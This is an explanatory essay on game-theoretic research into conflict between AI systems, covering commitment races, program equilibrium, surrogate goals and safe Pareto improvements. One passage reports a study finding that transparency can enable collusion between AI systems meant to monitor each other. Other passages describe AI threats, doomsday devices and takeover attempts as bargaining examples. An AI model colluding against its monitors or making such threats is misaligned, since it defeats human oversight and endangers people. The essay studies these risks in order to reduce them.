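# Concepts and theorems in the game theory of AI conflict

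## What is the dispute over the game theory of AI conflict?

AI conflict theory uses game theory to study how advanced AI systems could bargain, threaten, commit themselves and fight, and how to make costly conflict between them less likely. A small group of researchers, mostly at nonprofit institutes and a few universities, has developed it since about 2016. They have largely produced definitions, small worked examples and proofs about imagined agents. Critics say nobody has applied the proofs. Defenders reply that the lasting product was a set of ideas that changed how people think about a world with many powerful AI systems. Examples are the commitment race (a rush to make binding commitments before learning what others have committed to) and the safe Pareto improvement (a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were).

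### Chicken and the basic terms

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions each can take, and payoffs, which are numbers measuring how good each outcome is for each player. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other, and each must either swerve or drive on. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) uses the payoffs below, with driver A's payoff first in each cell.

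| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A drives on** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. If A drives on and B swerves, B would lose by driving on too (−10 instead of −1) and A would lose by swerving (0 instead of 1), so the pair is an equilibrium. The reverse, in which B drives on and A swerves, is also an equilibrium. Mutual swerving is not, because either driver could gain a point by driving on. Chicken also has an equilibrium in which the drivers choose at random. With these payoffs, each drives on one time in ten, so the other expects −0.1 from either action and has no reason to change. On average, the drivers crash once in a hundred meetings, and both do worse than if they had both swerved.

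A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off and at least one party better off. An outcome is efficient when no Pareto improvement on it is possible. In Chicken, every outcome except the crash is efficient, and moving from the crash to any of them is a Pareto improvement. Both drivers therefore want to avoid the crash, but they disagree about which other outcome they want. Clifton points out that a crash can happen because the drivers randomize or because each aims for a different equilibrium. Researchers on AI conflict think of wars, carried-out threats and failed negotiations in the same way, as outcomes that all the parties would have preferred to avoid.

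### Who built the theory, and why it is abstract

The field began partly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) presents results, developed at a MIRI workshop in April 2013, about programs that read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. The broadest research program came from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a nonprofit concerned with worst-case outcomes of advanced AI, which published Clifton's agenda in January 2020. Clifton argued that losses from failed bargaining may grow with the power of the bargainers, and that machines may differ from human negotiators in their ability to make credible commitments (to bind their future actions in a way that others believe), to modify themselves or build successors, and to model one another.

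Two groups of academic computer scientists followed. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) named the study of agents that can read each other's source code "open-source game theory" and posed ten open problems. They argued that existing game theory was poorly suited to such agents, since even a single game between two short, fully specified programs could have a counterintuitive outcome. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), at Carnegie Mellon University, set out a wider agenda in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems, had granted $500,000 to support Conitzer's new laboratory there.

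Conitzer and Oesterheld also explained why making each AI system safe on its own might not be enough. In their example, two agents each choose a quality level from 0 to 7, and the service they jointly provide has the lower of the two. Each agent's payoff is that quality, plus a bonus of 4 for the agent that chose the lower level, or 2 each if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 10, so the other has reason to drop to 5, and the undercutting ends only when both choose 0 and get 2 each. Humans, who care only about quality, get the worst possible service from two agents whose goals nearly match theirs. Adding more quality levels can bring the agents' goals as close to the humans' as desired without changing the result.

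This work deliberately avoids assuming any particular machine design. In 2020 nobody knew what design advanced AI would have, so Clifton's agenda had to allow for both single, unified agents with expansive goals and humans assisted by many narrow tools. Clifton therefore discussed cooperation failures in "fairly abstract terms" and favored questions relevant to a wide range of possible interactions. Similarly, Critch and colleagues stated their theorems without reference to any programming language, because a result about one invented language might not apply to agents written in another.

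Abstract results of this sort may not depend on today's technology, but they can still depend on assumptions that no technology will meet. The researchers knew this, and Clifton listed among the agenda's own questions whether and how its theoretical research would translate into the governance of AI. In its guidance for *Research Grants 2025*, the Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledges that nobody can be sure which work will matter for systems that do not yet exist, but it marks down theoretical analyses whose assumptions are so restrictive that they are unlikely to reveal anything about real advanced AI.

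The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has since moved its research closer to existing AI systems. Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025. According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, CLR now divides its research between undesirable personas in language models and safe Pareto improvements. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* includes plans for tests of how current models reason about commitments, a pitch to AI companies, and further conceptual work.

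### Concepts, models and theorems

"Theory" here can mean concepts, models or theorems, and the dispute is hard to follow without separating them. A concept is a named distinction. A model is a worked game with particular players, actions and payoffs. A theorem is a proved statement about a class of games.

Program equilibrium provides an example of both a concept and a theorem. The concept is an equilibrium among players who submit computer programs that can read each other's code. The usual illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's version, two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 4 and leaves the other with 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the ordinary game. Suppose instead that each player submits a program that cooperates if the other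 program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. The two copies cooperate. If one player switches to any other program, the remaining copy defects and the player who switched earns at most 1, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. The theorem, due to the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, who defined program equilibrium in 2004, describes which payoffs such equilibria can achieve. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates it. With some restrictions to make sure that the programs halt, a set of payoffs is achievable in a program equilibrium if and only if the players' strategies can produce it and it gives each player at least their minimax payoff, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold them.

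In Chicken, a driver's minimax payoff is −1, because the worst the other driver can do is drive on. Mutual swerving gives each driver 0, so by the theorem programs can sustain it, although it is not an equilibrium of the ordinary game. The two outcomes in which only one driver swerves also meet the theorem's condition. The theorem therefore adds stable outcomes but gives the drivers no way to choose among them, which was their original problem. Conitzer and Oesterheld call this problem, known as equilibrium selection, important and understudied.

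The exact-copy program is also fragile. Cooper and colleagues observe that if somebody in another community writes a slightly different version, the two versions will defect against each other. Conitzer and Oesterheld accept that this limits the practical relevance of the equilibrium. Much of the later mathematics is an attempt to fix the problem. Barasz and colleagues used programs that cooperate when they can prove that the opponent will cooperate. This works for short, legible code but may be impossible when the opponent is a large neural network. In 2019, Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, say 1%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what it does. The 1% guarantees that a chain of simulations eventually ends. Against this program, a player who always defects earns 4 one time in a hundred and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.03, compared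 with 3 for cooperating. Cooper and colleagues then proved that without a shared source of random numbers, programs that rely on simulation cannot reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem.

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled a question that Critch and colleagues had left open: what happens when a program that defects unless it can prove the other will cooperate meets one that cooperates unless it can prove the other will defect. They checked their results in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics. They also studied programs with only partial information about each other, and in their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments more transparency led to more cooperation. They consider this a danger because the cooperation they have in mind is collusion between AI systems that are supposed to monitor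 one another.

People can pick up a concept without learning the related model or theorem. For example, an engineer might absorb the idea that AI systems could make deals by inspecting each other's code without ever having heard of the exact-copy program or minimax payoffs.

### The charge and the defense

Critics charge that the specific results have not been applied. In its bluntest form, the charge is that no developer has designed a system around these theorems and no government has based a rule on them. Critics seldom write it in quite those words, and the closest published equivalent is a funding decision. In 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* announced that four organizations were offering up to $10 million for research on the safety of large populations of interacting AI agents. The terms, in Schmidt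 Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, exclude "toy systems". These include classical game-theoretic settings, unless the applicant has a credible method for extending the results to language-model agents with tools and memory in realistic environments. The terms also exclude purely conceptual work that lacks a technical element or a plausible path to implementation.

The funders name Clifton's agenda and Conitzer and Oesterheld's paper among the call's intellectual ancestors, and they invite proposals on mutually conditional commitments, citing Tennenholtz. So they are not dismissing the older work. They want research on the idea but won't fund more of the small games that introduced it. This is roughly what one would expect from the charge and the defense taken together.

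Defenders of this research say its concepts were its lasting contribution. People who study how research gets used distinguish instrumental use, in which someone applies a specific finding to a specific decision, from conceptual use, in which research changes how people see a problem. Critics focus on instrumental use, and defenders concede much of the criticism but say the research had conceptual use.

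Few authors state the defense in this form, which is reconstructed here from scattered remarks. Clifton wrote in 2020 that the peculiarities of machine agents called for "new conceptual tools". In a 2023 fundraising post, the Center on Long-Term Risk described its progress as better expertise in why AI systems might fight and when technical work done now could help, which is a claim about understanding. The UK's AI Security Institute comes closest to the general principle. In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, where it introduces its research priorities, the institute expects useful insights to come from "proposing new or different abstractions", but it is discussing AI alignment in general and what future research might achieve. None of these authors offers the remark as an answer to the charge.

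The defense succeeds only if the concepts have spread beyond the people who coined them. Citations are weak evidence of that, since an author can cite an agenda without using anything in it. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) says in its *Research* overview that the 2020 agenda remains influential, but this is also weak evidence, because it refers to influence on CLR's own current priorities.

To count as a contribution of the theory, a concept must also have originated there. Clifton drew on scholars of international politics who had long used Chicken to analyze crises, and on the political scientist James Fearon, who in 1995 listed the inability to commit credibly as one reason rational states go to war. Program equilibrium had forerunners in the 1980s. AI conflict theory may deserve credit for bringing existing concepts to new readers, but that is a smaller achievement than inventing them.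 Other concepts may have begun in an informal essay and been formalized later, in which case it is unclear what the proofs contributed.

Finally, the concepts must have improved the thinking of the people who adopted them. Their popularity doesn't establish this, because misleading ideas can spread as easily as useful ones. A 2026 post listed in CLR's overview of its research argues that common ways of framing bargaining problems are confused and hinder work on safe Pareto improvements. It singles out the assumption that agents play an equilibrium, which is the most widely shared idea in the field. Better evidence would be a case where one of these concepts helped someone notice a danger they would otherwise have missed, or drop a bad plan they would otherwise have kept.

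## What do "credible commitment" and "commitment race" explain?

A credible commitment binds one's future actions in a way that others believe. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the idea its classic form, using it to explain how bargaining ends. Any price between the most a buyer would pay and the least a seller would accept is better for both than no sale, and each knows that the other would rather concede than lose the deal. Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) that nothing in the situation itself settles the price. But a party can settle it by giving up its freedom to concede.

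Suppose a buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. The seller knows the house is worth more than that to the buyer, so a plain refusal to pay more is unconvincing. But the buyer can make an enforceable bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for the house. A price of $17,000 would then cost the buyer $22,000, more than the house is worth to them. The buyer would now really refuse to pay more, so the seller can either take $16,000 or lose the sale.

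Committing first works only if the other side learns of it in time. Schelling imagined a buyer and seller in a culture where nobody can go back on an offer made with the words "cross my heart". If each knows the other's limit, whoever makes such an offer first wins. But if they bargain by letter and the oath takes effect at signing, each may sign before the other's letter arrives. There is then no sale, because they have sworn to incompatible prices. Schelling added that someone who cannot receive messages may have the advantage, since news of the other's oath cannot deter them from swearing their own.

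### Why rational states fight

Schelling's buyer gains from being able to make a commitment, but in international politics the better-known problem is that states often can't make one. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when fighting is costly. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, the stronger has a 60% chance of winning a war, and war costs each side 10. War is then worth 50 to the stronger state and 30 to the weaker, so both would prefer any division that gives the stronger between 50 and 70 to war. An explanation of war between rational states therefore has to show why they fail to agree on such a division.

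Fearon found two convincing explanations for why states go to war instead of making a deal. One is that states have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it, so talking may not reveal which deals are acceptable. The other is a commitment problem, in which both sides can see a deal they would prefer to war, but at least one would have a reason to break it later and no higher authority can enforce it.

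Fearon's main example is preventive war, which his model can illustrate with invented numbers. A territory yields 1 a year, and two states value each year at 90% of the year before, so it is worth 10 in total. State B would win a war today with probability 70%, but because state A is growing stronger, B's chance falls to 30% from next year on. War lowers each side's payoff by 2. Fighting now is therefore worth 7 − 2 = 5 to B. If B waits, A can push it down next year to what B would get by fighting then, which is 3 − 2 = 1, or 0.1 a year. Even if A gives B the whole yield this year, peace is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 to B, so B attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept later. A permanent deal giving B 0.6 a year would be better for both states, since it would be worth 6 to B and 4 to A, while war is worth 5 and 1. A would promise that deal today, but B has no reason to believe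 that A will keep to it once A is strong.

Fearon said that the literature on war already contained both explanations in various forms, and that theorists needed to take the existing arguments apart and reassemble them. Later writers have applied his analysis to AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that both problems, especially commitment problems, create a significant risk of preemptive war as one state approaches artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than humans.

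### What AI might change

People can often get out of their commitments. In Schelling's house example, the seller can find the third party and offer a small sum to cancel the buyer's bet. National leaders can stake their reputations on a commitment, but they sometimes back down with their reputations intact. DiGiovanni suggests in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans cannot.

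A party can make a commitment credible by handing the decision to an agent that cannot change its instructions. Schelling pointed out that a negotiator gains power from instructions that are visibly hard to change. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda on safe Pareto improvements suggests that an AI system could similarly deploy subagents bound to instructions that others can audit. In Fearon's example, A could let such an agent control the yearly division, and B would no longer need to trust A's future decisions.

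Readable code also makes conditional commitments practical. The content of these commitments depends on what others do or commit to. A simple example is a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself.

Clifton's 2020 agenda describes two robots that read each other's programs and then each press a button. Reading the code proves little unless each robot can check that the other's program really controls the finger that presses the button. But if engineers solve such problems, AI may remove the commitment problem that drives states to war in Fearon's account.

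The ability to make credible commitments can also cause conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that it would allow several parties to lock in incompatible demands. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and need only a way to reach it. But when players disagree about which efficient outcome to aim for, they can use the same commitment device to make ultimatums credible.

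### Two demands on a pie of 100

A small game shows the danger. Two parties divide 100, and each locks in a demand of 40 or 60 without seeing the other's choice. If the demands total 100 or less, each party gets what it demanded. If both demand 60, they fight and get nothing.

| | B demands 40 | B demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 40** | 40, 40 | 40, 60 |
| **A demands 60** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

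A party that demands 40 always gets 40, while one that demands 60 gets 60 unless the other party has also locked in 60, in which case it gets nothing. If the chance of that is p, demanding 60 yields 60(1 − p) on average, which exceeds 40 whenever p is below one third. A party that puts the chance at 20% therefore expects 48 from demanding 60. If both parties hold that belief, both demand 60 and are certain to fight.

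The game has the same structure as Chicken, so it also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each party randomly demands 60 with probability 1/3. They therefore fight with probability 1/9. Each party's expected payoff is 40, the same amount it could get for certain by demanding 40.

A less damaging fight makes the larger demand more attractive, which raises the threshold. If fighting left each side with 20 instead of nothing, demanding 60 would be the better choice as long as p was below one half, and in the mixed equilibrium the parties would fight one time in four.

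### Kokotajlo's commitment race

If the parties can choose when to commit, each wants to commit first. A party that sees the other locked in at 60 can get 40 by giving way or nothing by fighting, so it gives way. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, a post on a forum for AI alignment researchers, described this dynamic among agents he called consequentialists. He used the word more narrowly than philosophers do, for agents that judge acts only by their expected consequences and don't care how their present choices came about. Such an agent ignores, for instance, whether it faces a bad choice because somebody threatened it.

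Kokotajlo called these agents "bullies" and "cowards". They make threats whenever they expect the victim to yield without retaliating, and they yield to credible threats because yielding then has better consequences than resisting. Concern for reputation usually restrains both habits, as when a child refuses to hand over lunch money for fear of inviting more demands. He argued that this concern may not be enough to restrain them when the stakes are high enough.

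The order of commitments in this race depends on what each agent has learned about the other when it commits, not on clock time. An agent that works out the other's commitment by reading its code, or by thinking hard about how it reasons, is in the same position as someone who has received a sworn letter. Learning can therefore hurt an agent. One that discovers a locked demand of 60 will settle for 40. If it had remained ignorant and optimistic, it might have locked in 60 itself, and another agent that foresaw this might have asked for less. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it thinks carefully about the others, even though they would do better as a group if they learned more first.

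Some decision theorists have proposed that agents should be "updateless", following the policy that would have looked best before they received their current information. An updateless agent does not give in merely because it has learned of a threat. Kokotajlo saw becoming updateless as a way of entering the commitment race, since it amounts to making many commitments at once, based on the beliefs the agent holds at that moment.

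His main example involves two AI systems that both mean to behave reasonably. Each commits to punishing bullies heavily, but they define bullying by different, respectable ideas of fairness. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution picks the division with the largest product of the two parties' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. Suppose A and B must divide 100 units, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. A has no use for more than 50 units, while B can use all 100. The Nash solution gives each 50, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 33 and B about 67. If A has committed to the Nash solution and B to the other, each sees the other's demand as bullying, and they go to war.

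Kokotajlo presented his post as an attempt to generalize a problem people had been thinking about since at least 2016, a date he later corrected to 2009. He credited Scott Garrabrant, Wei Dai and Abram Demski with having already described the version involving updateless agents. Schelling had earlier used crossed letters to show how commitments can collide, and an unreachable bargainer to show how ignorance can be an advantage. In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined two people on an island, one who always carries out threats and one who has learned always to ignore them, who both die after a careless threat over a coconut.

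In Schelling's version, the parties make conflicting commitments because the mail is slow, so faster mail would help them. In the AI version, an agent can learn about another just by reasoning, but it may choose not to if it expects to lose by knowing, and then better communication doesn't help.

People rarely ruin themselves in commitment races, and Kokotajlo considered whether AI systems would be different. A person can hardly just decide to seek revenge for life, whereas an AI might only need to change its code. Others could also verify the AI's commitment more easily. He did not call disaster the default outcome, and he described his claims as "weakly held".

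### Why capable AIs could still miscoordinate

An obvious reply to Kokotajlo's account is that sufficiently clever agents would write better commitments. DiGiovanni (2026) considers this reply in *Taboo "equilibrium"*, and grants that two AIs, Alice and Bob, have overcome the problem of private information and can make fully credible conditional commitments by submitting programs. These assumptions remove both of Fearon's causes of war. DiGiovanni then examines the ways Bob might try to guarantee that his demand is compatible with Alice's, and finds a gap in each. DiGiovanni concludes that no guarantee exists, but rejects the stronger claim that conflict is inevitable.

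Suppose Alice has registered her program on a trusted server. Bob can avoid a clash by reading it before choosing his own. But Alice may have foreseen this and included a clause that demands more if Bob has visited the server, because if he looks first, he probably intends to adapt. In the game above, Bob can look and settle for 40, or stay away and lock in 60. Staying away is better on average if he thinks there is less than a one-third chance that Alice demands 60 when he stays away. Whether he takes the risk depends on his values, his tolerance for risk and how he thinks a fight would go.

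Bob could instead stay away from the server and build the flexibility into his own program. The program demands 60 unless that would clash with Alice's demand, in which case it drops to 40. This does better than a plain demand of 40, because it gets 60 whenever Alice asks for only 40. But if Alice's program rigidly demands 60, Bob's program drops and gets 40. If both programs are flexible, both drop and get 40 each. If both are rigid, they fight. These payoffs match the table above, with "flexible" in place of 40 and "rigid" in place of 60, so Alice and Bob each have the same reason to be rigid as they had to demand 60.

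The last hope is that Alice and Bob think alike. Under some decision theories, an agent treats its own choice as determining the choices of agents that reason the same way, or as evidence about them. If Alice and Bob both followed such a theory and were similar enough, each could make a moderate demand, expecting the other to do the same. DiGiovanni replies that two agents with the same decision theory can still have different decision procedures. Alice and Bob might model the situation differently, focus on different evidence about each other, or approximate ideal reasoning in different ways. They may also have seen different evidence by the time they commit.

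The argument depends mainly on what Bob believes about Alice. If he is sure that she will demand 60, he asks for 40 and they don't fight. DiGiovanni adds that Bob has a reason not to find out what she will demand, so he may act on badly wrong beliefs. Alice's past behavior won't necessarily correct those beliefs, because she may have formed her habits in encounters with lower stakes.

### Objections and proposed remedies

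Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, responded to Kokotajlo that races occur only among agents that behave foolishly when they meet an apparently committed opponent. His example was the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes a split of $10 and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. If the proposer demands $6 and Yudkowsky thinks $5 is fair, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than $5, so demanding $6 gains nothing, however early the proposer committed to it. The drawback of this policy is that the responder sometimes turns down $4.

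Kokotajlo agreed that truly rational agents would probably handle such cases well, but he worried about the systems people will actually build. By textbook accounts, a rational agent gives the best response to what others do. This is the cowardice he described, and developers might build it in or an AI might pick it up. Wei Dai doubted that a general solution was known even in theory. Yudkowsky then conceded that there was a basic structural problem he did not know how to resolve, and said he had been describing properties that a solution would need.

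Another problem is that both players can use the policy. A player who thinks the fair split gives them $6 can treat a demand for $5 as greedy and accept it with a probability just below 4/5, so Yudkowsky's side expects less than $4. DiGiovanni (2023) states this objection in general form in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. A commitment to fair demands prevents conflict if everyone makes the same commitment, or if the other side adapts its policy to yours. But you refused to adapt to their policy because you did not want them to exploit you, and they may have refused to adapt to yours for the same reason.

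Yudkowsky also suggested a way to make the clash less damaging. Each side starts from the outcome it considers fair and then offers a series of alternatives, each worse for itself and slightly worse for the other, until the two series meet. Neither gains by starting with a greedier idea of fairness, and the result, though wasteful, is better than a fight. In a 2023 post, DiGiovanni accepts this but questions whether both sides would agree to the procedure. An AI that expects its counterpart to back down anyway may refuse, reasoning that agreeing would remove the counterpart's fear of a fight and so encourage bolder demands. The counterpart could promise not to demand more, but to make that promise credible it would have to prove how it would have behaved in circumstances that never arose.

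*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) disputes a different part of the argument, the time pressure. An agent loses its advantage only when it looks at the other's commitment, so it can think for as long as it likes before looking. When both sides reveal their commitments, a graduated punishment does little damage if their demands overlap slightly and is ruinous only if they overlap a lot. Each side destroys whatever the other takes beyond what its own demand leaves, plus half a point for every point by which its own final share falls short of its demand. If both demand 51% of a pie, each ends up with 47%.

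In the game of 40 and 60, the same rule gives each side 20 when both demand 60. For parties whose beliefs don't change, that is better than nothing. But as calculated above, a conflict payoff of 20 makes demanding 60 the better choice whenever the chance that the other side also demands 60 is below one half, rather than one third. Parties that adjust to the softer punishment will clash more often, and in the mixed equilibrium each still expects 40. Safe Pareto improvements are meant to avoid this effect.

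The post's author soon lost confidence for another reason. Within a day of publication, the author put the chance that the solution works at 75%, because thinking clearly about one's own commitment might involve imagining the other party accurately enough to feel the force of its threats. Three days later the author reported a possibly fatal flaw. A sensible agent could add an exception to its own commitment and yield to any agent that had become what the post calls a rock with an ultimatum, provided that agent did so without knowing about the exception. The exception seems harmless, since it can't have encouraged agents that didn't know about it. But if agents add it, becoming a rock benefits those who do so in ignorance, and the race starts again. The author still thought the graduated punishment would stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

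Another proposal changes the rules for making commitments rather than the agents. A researcher whom Clifton mentored suggested a shared platform, such as a blockchain or an international body, on which every commitment stays revocable for a fixed time. During that time, each party submits a final decision that stays sealed until the deadline. Only the party that committed later may make its decision depend on the other's. Suppose Alice commits to "drive on" in a game of Chicken, and Bob does the same a second later without having seen her commitment. With a one-minute delay, Bob has time to notice and submit a decision to withdraw if Alice does not. Alice keeps her commitment, so Bob swerves and they avoid a crash.

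The delay breaks the symmetry between Alice and Bob and gives them time to find out whether complicated commitments clash. Bob could still refuse to withdraw, hoping to frighten Alice, but he would be giving up a safe option. The larger weakness, which the proposer acknowledged, is adoption, because an agent can make irrevocable commitments elsewhere. The platform therefore needs members who punish outside commitments, even though punishing leaves them worse off.

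A more basic objection is that commitment races may rarely matter. If one AI is far stronger than the others, it can take what it wants and has little need to bargain. Kokotajlo accepted that commitment races might be unimportant on Earth if power were lopsided enough. The concept is most useful when several systems of similar power face one another, none can easily overrule the rest, and their commitments are hard to reverse.

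### An argument without a theorem

Schelling came to the idea of commitment with very little mathematics. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled that it occurred to him in graduate school while he was reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the founding text of game theory, which he had not read. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing examples of it, before he wrote it up.

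The AI version needs little more mathematics. The inequality 60(1 − p) > 40 is school algebra, and showing that flexible programs recreate the original game only requires filling in four cells of a table. Yet the argument contradicts two natural assumptions, that better ways of making promises always favor peace and that agents skilled at cooperating will also be skilled at bargaining. It also counts against the plan to "just train" the fair policy, with no other safeguard. In the discussion of the 2023 post, DiGiovanni gave this plan as an example of a probably bad decision about early AI systems, and suggested instructing AIs to be cautious about such problems when they cannot consult humans. A developer could follow this advice without reading a proof, though DiGiovanni cited no developer who had dropped the plan because of it.

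People have used the term "commitment race" informally, without an agreed account of the mechanism. In 2026, seven years after Kokotajlo's post, DiGiovanni knew of no public writing that explained precisely why waiting or conditioning would fail, and avoided relying on the term because it had gathered too many associations. The concept also does not give a value for p. Kokotajlo and DiGiovanni both expect capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict most of the time, but neither has a way to estimate how often they would fail.

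## What is a safe Pareto improvement, and what did the proofs add?

Researchers who work on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) accept that demands will sometimes clash. They look for ways to make clashes less harmful without leaving any party worse off, however each would have bargained. But as the game of 40 and 60 showed, both sides have reason to demand more when a clash would do less harm. The parties therefore have to make the conflict less harmful and still bargain as though it were as bad as before.

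### Surrogate goals

The first proposal of this kind concerned threats. Caspar Oesterheld made it in unpublished work at the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2016, according to the center's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann described it in a 2017 blog post and coined the term "surrogate goals". Yudkowsky independently considered something similar.

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an owner gives an agent so that others aim their threats at it instead of at what the owner values. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the example of Alice, who wants money but cares even more about staying alive. Bob might threaten to kill her unless she pays. Alice therefore changes her values so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across, and Bob threatens to make the sphere instead. Alice may still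 pay, because she now dreads the sphere, but if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, nobody dies.

Spheres of that size have to be rare, or Alice's new goal would distort her everyday behavior. The new goal should also be separate from the old one. If she had chosen "prevent murder", a single death threat would target both. Her dislike should grow with the size of the sphere, so that Bob can raise the stakes by threatening to make a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat. Bob also has to believe that she has changed. Once she has, she would rather keep it quiet, because publicity invites threats. Baumann therefore suggested that she announce the change before making it.

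Baumann also argued that the change should make threatening Alice neither more nor less attractive. If Bob finds it easier to make spheres than to commit murders, he will threaten her more often. If the change hurts Bob, he has a reason to punish Alice for making it by harming the things she originally cared about. This balance is hard to get right, because advances in mining could make platinum cheap.

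DiGiovanni has since stated the condition more precisely. Suppose a threat against the sphere would cost Bob 10 to carry out, and an equally credible threat against Alice's life would cost him slightly more. Suppose also that Alice is equally likely to give in to either threat. Bob then prefers to threaten the sphere, and he has almost no reason to change what he demands. Alice gives in as often as before, but the threats Bob carries out are less bad for both of them. She does not have to change her values in general, as long as she responds to this kind of threat in the right way.

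Yudkowsky doubted that such a change would last. An agent that truly cares about platinum spheres has a reason to protect them with another surrogate goal, or to stop caring about them so that nobody can exploit it. Baumann replied that the agent could commit to making no further changes, and did not think the problem was insurmountable. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents built on language models. In its example, the agent's surrogate goal is to prevent money from being burned.

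### Simulated conflict

The other standard case is simulated conflict. The parties bargain as they otherwise would, but if bargaining fails, they honor the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. The simplest simulation is a lottery. In the earlier example, the stronger state would win a territory worth 100 with probability 60%. A lottery with the same odds is worth 60 to that state and 40 to the weaker one, so each saves the 10 it would have spent on fighting.

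The states have to agree on the odds, but not on what division would be fair. Agreeing on the odds is harder if each state has private information about its strength.

An SPI can also leave most of a conflict in place. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, A and B are negotiating over which values to instill in a successor AI. A will demand half no matter what, and B will demand 80% and trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. Each could add a clause that applies only if the other has added one too. Under the clause, they keep their original demands, but if these clash, both attempt a takeover without doomsday devices. Both prefer this fight to annihilation.

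### The formal definition

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021; journal version 2022) generalized the idea. In its setting, each player delegates to a representative, such as a hired expert or a software agent, and trusts it to play well without knowing how it will play. The players can jointly change the game by limiting the representatives' actions and telling them to pursue different payoffs.

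The main example involves two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil. Each can demand the desert or refrain, with or without an army. Raising an army is always better, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one, which gives the invader 5 and the victim −5. The countries' representatives will therefore arm if left to themselves, and if both demand the desert, they fight. The countries instead instruct them to go without armies, but to treat a clash of demands as though it were a war.

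| | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the representatives pursue without armies | Countries' real payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both demand** | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| **Only Aliceland demands** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Only Bobbesia demands** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Both refrain** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same choice as before, so they will presumably make the same demands. But when both demand the desert, the countries no longer go to war, and each gets 1 instead of −3.

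Let Γ be the original game, Γˢ the modified game, and Π(Γ) the outcome that the representatives produce when they play Γ. The players' own payoffs, given by u, may differ from those the representatives pursue. The modified game is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) if, with certainty, u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) for every player.

The definition of an SPI doesn't involve probabilities, so the countries may have no idea whether their representatives would fight half the time or one time in sixteen, the rate in the game's symmetric equilibrium. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) explains why this is useful. In Chicken, each driver may expect the other to swerve, and then no fixed deal looks like an improvement to both. The drivers also have reason to lie about what they expect, since one who claims to be sure of winning can ask for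 more. They don't need to agree on what to expect before accepting an SPI, because both can see that they gain whatever would have happened.

### Outcome correspondence

Showing that a modified game is an SPI requires some link between how the representatives would play the two games. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this link an outcome correspondence, a rule of the form "if the representatives would have produced this outcome in the old game, they will produce one of these outcomes in the new one". They proved that a modified game is an SPI if and only if some outcome correspondence takes every old outcome only to new outcomes that are at least as good for every player. The proof takes a few lines and follows almost directly from the definitions. The more substantive part of their work is two assumptions about how representatives behave.

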